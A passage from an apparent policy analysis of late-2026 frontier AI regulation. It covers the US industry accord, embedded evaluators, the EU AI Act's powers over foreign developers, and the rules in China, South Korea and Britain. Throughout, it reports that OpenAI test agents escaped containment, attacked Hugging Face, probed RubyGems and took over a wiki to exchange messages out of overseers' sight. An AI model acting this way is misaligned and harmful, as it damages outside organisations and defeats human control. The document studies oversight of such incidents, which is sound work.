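The schedule is also awkward, because the auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the standards for the controls they will assess. They can use that month to learn how the company works, and perhaps to comment on the drafts. But if they help write the standards, they will later be judging their own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised a related and fair concern about who audits the auditors, though her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms.

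Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, identified two further gaps. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" in which the companies will monitor how models behave, and the accord contains no clear penalty for missing a deadline. The companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This should spare officials six separate conversations and help the companies agree on common methods, but it could also make it harder for officials to notice if one company is doing much worse than the rest.

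### Embedded evaluators and a proposed standards body

Congress has not filled these gaps. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid technical change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by the House AI task force, and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation on the subject, according to Duball.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make part of the voluntary system mandatory by requiring frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement, in which evaluators would have "employee-like access" and could verify that a company keeps its safety commitments.

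Embedded evaluators would be more likely than visiting investigators to catch a problem early. METR's investigators reached OpenAI after the July attack and examined a period that the company had chosen. Evaluators working alongside OpenAI's staff since the spring might have heard about the message board in May or questioned the decision to let the evaluation run on 27 June. They might not have been able to change that decision, however. The on-call staff already had the information and misjudged it, so an evaluator without the right to stop the work could only have argued with them.

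Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach in July, a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

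The comparison with finance sets a demanding standard. FINRA, a private organisation, writes rules for US stockbrokers, examines them and can fine them or bar them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so they cannot simply resign and keep trading if they dislike a decision. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

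An AI standards body without such a law would have only the powers its members agreed to. If it failed a model that a company had spent billions of dollars developing, the company could leave, dispute the test or release the model anyway. Microsoft and Amazon could stay out, as they have with the accord. The body could still publish common tests, which would be better than each company inventing its own. But Congress would have to act to give it the power to make AI companies obey, as FINRA can with brokers.

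Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release, and wanted three or four leading Chinese developers to take part. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them, but they would also have reason to exaggerate what they found and to learn what they could from a rival's unreleased model. Including Chinese companies would make the scheme more international than any other proposal in Washington, but much harder to secure.

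### Whether self-regulation can work without enforcement

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The companies set dates for their four general promises just over nine weeks after signing them, while Congress could not agree on a bill. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg said it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The accord leaves room for later legislation.

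Most of the people who know how to monitor thousands of AI agents work for the companies, so a rule written without them could easily require the wrong safeguard. In other industries, voluntary standards have often come before legal ones, which gave legislators tested standards to adopt.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The race is the most serious problem for self-regulation. A company that delays a model for three months bears all the losses from the delay, while the public shares the benefit and competitors may win customers. Even if every signatory would prefer that all of them be careful, each might hesitate to be careful alone. Penalties help because they make carelessness expensive for every company at once.

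Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She said they need agreed measurements, a way to tell the right outsiders about a failed check, a clear division of responsibilities and a rule that the company must fix the problems evaluators find. The accord includes a promise to fix problems, but leaves the board to make sure that happens.

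Lawsuits supply some of the missing pressure. Besides the state's case over the July attack, OpenAI faces a class action under a California law on computer access and fraud. Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", a sign that its lawyers take the danger seriously. But unpredictable liability is a poor guide to conduct, because a company that knows it may have to pay after something goes wrong still doesn't know how much monitoring would be enough.

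SB 53 offers a way to make the voluntary system enforceable. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate industry best practices, and then to follow those frameworks. If the six companies agree on minimum controls in January and write them into their frameworks as firm commitments, California could, without a new federal law, seek penalties from any large developer that broke its own commitments.

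That route depends on companies choosing to write the controls down and on SB 53 remaining in force. Congress has already tried to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If a federal law pre-empted SB 53 without setting penalties of its own, the companies' promises would be as unenforceable as they were at the signing.

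## Can the European Union oversee companies based elsewhere?

The European Union can oversee foreign AI companies because the EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission can demand the company's documents, test its models, require it to withdraw them and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No US authority has a comparable set of powers over frontier developers. However, by early December 2026, the only power the Commission was known to have used was requesting information. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing, such as the prototype that caused most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack.

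### Why the Act reaches American and Chinese developers

The Act's duties depend on where a company offers its model, regardless of where it trains the model. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. OpenAI meets this definition by selling a bank in Frankfurt access to its model, and a Chinese developer could meet it by letting European businesses download a model for free. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it to keep the technical documents and deal with the Commission.

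This gives the EU influence over any company that wants European customers. But if a company never offers a model in the EU, the Act imposes no duties on it for that model, even if the model's agents attack computers there.

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, although the company can try to show otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. The Act sets no minimum revenue for these duties, so a well-funded start-up that California could not penalise might still face a European fine.

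Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it assigns the work to its AI Office. Christoph, a technology governance researcher, welcomed this arrangement in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). By contrast, 27 national authorities share enforcement of EU privacy law, and differences in their resources and approach have slowed it.

### What developers must do

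Article 55 of the Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
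- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentioned AI acting outside human control as a risk that had recently drawn public attention.

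Unlike California under SB 53, the Commission can decide that a company's safeguards are inadequate even if the company followed its own framework. A safety team that set a weak threshold and met it might therefore satisfy California but not the Commission.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or who inside the company should check it. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show they comply with Article 55, while the others must satisfy the Commission another way.

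Signatories must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before they place a model on the market, they must also prepare a report that describes the model's risks and safeguards and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The Office must normally receive the report by the day of release. It does not have to approve the release, but it sees more than the summaries SB 53 requires.

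The code also divides responsibility for risk within the company. A board committee or similar body should oversee the risks, and named managers should be responsible for handling them. Other staff should support and monitor those managers, and someone else, such as a chief auditor, should assure the board that the process works. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies may adapt this arrangement to their size and structure.

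Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model with systemic risk, in addition to their own testers. They can skip this if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if they search for a suitable evaluator without finding one. These exceptions are understandable, as few people can do the work, but a company in a hurry could use them to argue for skipping outside evaluation. Outside evaluation is otherwise required, although the word "may" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that it is optional.

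The code sets stricter deadlines for reporting incidents than SB 53, which normally allows 15 days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company should first report what it knows, record what is missing and fill in the gaps later. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving its model, it has five days from learning of the model's involvement.

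Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer. According to Christoph, the Commission has said that signatories will enjoy greater trust and that other companies can expect more requests for information. Meta still has the same duties under Article 55 as its competitors, but it gave up an agreed way of meeting them.

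### From a request for documents to a fine

The Act's powers increase in severity, but the Commission does not have to exhaust one before using another:

| Article | What the Commission can do | What the company can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A possible fine for refusing, or for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts | A demand for access to the model, including its source code |
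| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Usually a structured dialogue first, in which it can offer binding commitments |
| 101 | Impose a fine | A ceiling of 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The wording of Article 93 is deceptively mild. The Commission "requests" measures, but it can fine a company that ignores the request.

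The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, gives the Commission's power to evaluate models much of its practical force. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the Commission's testers, so that the company cannot learn which tests to prepare for. The Commission can therefore already demand the kind of access that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for evaluators in the United States.

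In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find on first examination that a company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. In principle, then, the Commission could stop a European launch in time, which no outside official can do under SB 53.

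Fines take longer because the Commission must first tell the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Internal warnings could help prove negligence, and the Commission can request them under Article 91. OpenAI's records of the 27 June alarm are the kind of evidence a regulator would want.

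A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year could be fined up to €600 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of its annual turnover.

For the larger company, €600 million is about 11 days' revenue. That is a serious penalty, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the breach, so a first offender would probably pay less than the maximum. A company might accept the risk of a fine if it expected to earn more by launching ahead of its competitors. A recall would be harder to treat as a business expense, because the company would lose European customers for as long as the recall lasted.

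### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

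The European Commission has sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced AI models, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the developers. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The widely reported figure of more than 30 companies refers to separate requests about copyright, not to the safety questions.

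On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. The Commission did not confirm until December that the two companies were among the recipients of its requests. Also on 9 October, Virkkunen addressed a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that Virkkunen told the panel one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

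In a speech in Dublin five days later, Virkkunen again described the requests without naming a company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the two companies. Constantin relayed Euronews' report that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that a Commission spokesperson had told Bloomberg the Commission was assessing replies from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

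The date of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain. Stanciuc places them in October, but Virkkunen's remarks that month could describe the August requests, a later set or both. In August she told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among those providers, then for several weeks after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, their cooperation would have spared them formal questions, which they would have had a legal duty to answer truthfully.

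Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was studying the answers.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it has reported other incidents less consistently. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

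In a third case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this incident either. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* relayed a Reuters story in which Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. Regnier's confirmation is the better evidence. He refused to say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew of the incident weeks before the company acknowledged it publicly on 5 September. The report may therefore have arrived too late to satisfy the Act, but outsiders cannot tell.

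Part of the problem is how the Act defines a serious incident. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that takes over an abandoned website may have done none of these things. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly, since the Hugging Face attack was the most serious of the known cases. That reading would be defensible, but it would leave the AI Office without early signs of agents misbehaving together. In May, the wiki and the RubyGems activity would have been useful warnings of what happened in July.

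Regnier became blunter on 11 September, when he told reporters that it was "high time" for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall over particular incidents, but thought a recall unlikely.

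### Does the Act cover a model under test?

To penalise OpenAI for the July attack itself, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied to the models involved. The agents ran on more than one model, and the legal position differs between them.

The research prototype is a harder case because OpenAI never intended to release it. On a plain reading, the company therefore never supplied it to anyone on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

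The Commission told MLex (2026) that even internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. The introduction to the Act partly supports this view. It exempts a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot might therefore count as being on the market. The argument is weaker for a prototype taking a hacking test, unless the Commission argued that the attack itself affected people's rights.

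OpenAI would also have the research exemption in Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules. The prototype was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, while the duty to report incidents applies to companies whose models are on the market.

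The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory to collect data about how well it does its intended job. OpenAI planned a contained test, but the agents reached the real world. A court could decide that a company should not benefit from an exemption for contained research when its containment has failed, but it would have to stretch the definition to do so.

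The Commission has a much better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Sol was already on sale in Europe, as Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents involving it. A test of a model already on the market does not take place "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing Sol with some safeguards switched off, in a form that no customer could buy. This defence is weaker than its defence for the prototype, because Article 55 covers the model and not only the version customers see.

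Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also concluded that OpenAI had to report the July attack, but warned that companies might not have to report similar incidents in future. For example, if the prototype had acted without Sol, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not have to tell the AI Office anything, even though the damage to Hugging Face could have been just as great.

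The Commission could also focus on the company's risk assessment instead of the attack. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, so the drafters did not intend the duty to begin only at launch. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If OpenAI was developing its next products in an environment that agents could escape, the Commission might say that the company had not properly assessed the risks from developing its models. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far, because the research exemption applies to the whole Act, including Article 55.

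Timing is another obstacle. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the provision on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack ended. OpenAI could object to any fine for what it did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate safeguards or a failure to report continued into August.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging incidents one at a time does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover escapes like these. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued against any reading that creates a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its test environment. Both are right about what the law should achieve, but Uuk's argument is stronger as a case for amending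 or clarifying the Act than as an interpretation of its current wording.

Küsters proposed a smaller change, in which the Commission could explain in the Code of Practice or in guidance how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release. He pointed to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. Companies would still be free to experiment, but the AI Office would hear when an experiment harmed someone outside the company. This could be quicker than amending the Act, though a company that had not signed the code could challenge guidance that went further than the Act.

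### Too few staff

The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen gave a similar figure earlier in the year (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Christoph cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

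These numbers matter because the outside investigators of the July attack found that even a single incident at one company produced a great deal of evidence to read. A unit of 36 could probably investigate one or two companies thoroughly, but it could not routinely check what every provider of a powerful model claims about its safeguards.

The Commission's Scientific Panel can alert it to systemic risks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The Commission can also appoint outside experts if they are independent of the companies. But the people best qualified to evaluate these models often have contracts with the developers, and the Commission must consider any contract from the previous 12 months when it judges an expert's independence.

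### Political pressure

The Commission must also decide how far to confront companies that the US government regards as national assets. In August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to US technology companies. The Commission still fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million that December under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Later that month, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

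The X case shows that the Commission will fine a large American company despite such threats, but the fine came two years after proceedings opened. A frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period, so an AI case that took as long would end with a judgement about models that few people still used. Interim measures and binding commitments could work faster, if the Commission is willing to use them.

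Companies have also pressed for lighter rules inside Europe. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or later. It left the duties and powers for general-purpose models in place, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) noted.

A recall would test this resolve most, because European businesses that depend on the model would lose it too. It might also achieve little. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. That conflicts with Article 93, but he also argued that a restriction might not matter if the model stayed available on the internet. This is a problem for models with publicly downloadable weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on servers they control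 and could cut off European customers if the Commission required it, but their staff could continue testing the same models in California.

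## What do Britain, China and South Korea require?

China requires developers to pass a government review before they offer a generative AI service to the public. South Korea requires the developers of the largest models to manage risks and report the results to a ministry, but the maximum fine is about $20,000. Britain has no law written for frontier developers, and its government wants countries to agree on principles before it proposes one.

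| | China | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What standard applies? | A state standard, mostly about content | Risk management duties, with details left to the company | None in law for frontier models |
| What must the company disclose? | Its self-assessment and test materials, to the internet regulator | The results of its risk management, to the science ministry | Whatever it agrees to share |
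| Who judges? | The internet regulator, before public launch | The science ministry | No regulator with power over releases |
| What follows from failure? | No public launch, or suspension of the service | An order to correct the failure, then a small fine | Criticism |
| Does it cover foreign developers? | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Yes, if they affect Korean users or the Korean market | There are no frontier duties to extend to them |
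| Do officials see the safety team's work? | Mainly its tests of the product's answers | Yes, in the form the company submits | Only if the company agrees |

### China's review before launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The filing works more like a licence than a notification, because a company must complete it before opening the service to the public.

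The company assesses the service itself or hires someone else to do it. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials try out the service and send the application to the national office for a final decision. A company that builds its product on another company's approved model can use a simpler registration.

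A national standard sets out what the assessment should cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Reviewers also read at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must be acceptable.

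These figures, which the government sets, are far more specific than anything in California's SB 53. But they measure what a chatbot tells its users, so a model could pass every test and still be able to break into a well-defended network. An earlier version of the standard, from 2024, advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but set no pass mark for either. Officials therefore see some of a safety team's work, mostly on forbidden or harmful answers.

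China's regulator can stop a launch in advance by refusing a filing, which California cannot do. It can also have a service suspended or demand an explanation of a model's training data and algorithms. Other laws on cybersecurity and data provide for fines. The public can find out that a service passed its tests, but not what they revealed.

The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese equivalent of the prototype that attacked Hugging Face would probably need no filing. They cover foreign companies that serve the public in mainland China, and the regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The measures give China little influence over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models there.

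### Chinese developers' promises and safety teams

Voluntary commitments cover some of what the filing leaves out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assign teams to manage risk, test models by trying to make them misbehave, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and research the dangers of the most advanced systems. The commitments carry no penalties and set no level of capability at which a company must stop.

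Chinese developers have disclosed much less about their safety teams than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, all based outside China. DeepSeek did publish safety results that year, in a *Nature* paper about its R1 model. DeepSeek rated the model alone as moderately safe, roughly level with an older OpenAI model, and safer with the company's own filters added. Outsiders can use these results to compare R1 with other models, but not to learn who at DeepSeek could have delayed its release.

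Chinese law may soon cover more of AI development. At a press conference held by China's economic planning agency on 3 November 2026, officials announced that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no single national law devoted to AI. The government also plans safety standards for AI systems from development through deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, found no date or finished text for the rules.

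Standards that covered development could require companies to test a model for loss of control while it was still inside the company, where the current filing rules are weakest. Their effect would depend largely on whether they were mandatory, since many Chinese national standards are only recommendations. It would also depend on whether officials asked for a developer's internal test results or only for a certificate that it had followed the standard.

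### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It made South Korea the first country to formally set safety requirements for frontier systems, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Rules for such models had already applied in the EU, a bloc of countries, for five months.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the heaviest duties start at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. SB 53 uses the same threshold. Computing power alone may not trigger the duties, because the US government's International Trade Administration lists two further criteria: the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could broadly affect people's fundamental rights. A company could therefore argue that a very large model falls outside the duties, and the second criterion is vague enough to make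 that argument hard to settle.

A developer with a qualifying model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life. It must also have a system for managing incidents and submit the results of both to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law firm Baker Botts found these requirements in a draft notice that accompanied the decree implementing the Act. They are closer to a frontier safety team's work than China's test questions are. But the company chooses what goes into its submission, so a tester's objection might never reach the ministry.

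The Act separately regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in areas where mistakes can seriously affect people's lives or rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both sets of rules. A hospital tool built on a frontier model might do so.

Foreign developers are covered if their systems affect users or the market in South Korea. Those with no address there must appoint a domestic representative if they pass any one of three thresholds, which ZwillGen, another law firm, gives as:

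- total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million)
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $7 million)
- at least one million daily users in South Korea.

In September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named both companies as subject to the rule. The ministry can contact the representative in Korea, which is useful when the people who ran the tests are in San Francisco, but this does not give Korean officials a right to question those people.

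South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, roughly a fiftieth of SB 53's maximum for one violation. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ministry can fine a company for failing to tell users about AI when the Act requires it, failing to appoint a representative, or ignoring an order to correct a violation. It cannot impose a fine for poor risk management alone, so if a developer neglected to test a frontier model, the ministry could fine it only if it disobeyed an order to do the testing.

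Even those fines are on hold, because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. But the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

Accounts differ on what officials can do during the grace period. AlgeriaTech wrote that only fines are deferred, until 22 January 2027, and that the ministry can still inspect companies, demand data and suspend a dangerous service. CoinGeek, relaying a Korean newspaper, reported that the government would conduct no investigations and impose no sanctions in that time. Both could be right if the ministry has these powers but has decided not to use them. A company could then delay its safety work for a year with little risk of a penalty, unless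 something went badly wrong. The government may also extend the grace period, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

The National Assembly is already considering nine amendments that members introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Its sponsors introduced it on 25 June, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

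On 6 November the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The two bills on dangerous models and agents fit that approach because both would amend the Act, but neither would accomplish much without a larger penalty.

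### Britain's missing AI bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the commitment that year in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, but has not introduced the legislation. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, noted that ministers gained some powers to regulate AI safety under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used these powers by October.

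Existing British laws apply mostly to whoever uses an AI system. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, defended this in a written answer, arguing that AI has so many uses that the vast majority of systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications, because the employer decides how to use it, but it works badly for a model that can cause harm during testing, before it has any users.

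In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that would also place duties on the companies that design AI. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. It wants a single independent regulator that could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Some high-risk systems would need advance approval, and the law would ban the most dangerous uses.

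British regulators currently cannot test a model before release or block it, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) pointed out. Companies work with the government's AI Security Institute voluntarily. In its reply to the committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focused more directly on frontier developers. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal power to examine models, too few controls on training and internal use, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could apply to a test like OpenAI's in July, which a law limited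 to released products would not cover.

On 13 October, members of the same parliamentary committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about that evidence (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The committee can criticise a developer in public, but it cannot fine one or delay a model.

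Narayan gave a stranger reason for not legislating. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, he argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the necessary data centres and energy, and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted the lawyer John Buyers, who thought the minister was overstating the law. Copyright owners could sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. Narayan's argument also applies only to models trained in Britain. A model trained in California could still be sold to British customers or attack British computers during a test.

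Prime Minister Andy Burnham makes a better argument, that common principles would ensure governments were "all talking the same language". He told a parliamentary committee this on 30 November, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). His four principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that does good. The checks might involve experts working inside the companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wants such principles in place before further national legislation, and hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to them in November 2027.

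Most leading developers are in the United States and China, where British officials cannot easily inspect an office or enforce an order. If Britain alone wrote strict rules, a company might withhold its best models from British customers and keep developing them elsewhere. A safety team might also have to prepare several versions of the same report to meet different national rules.

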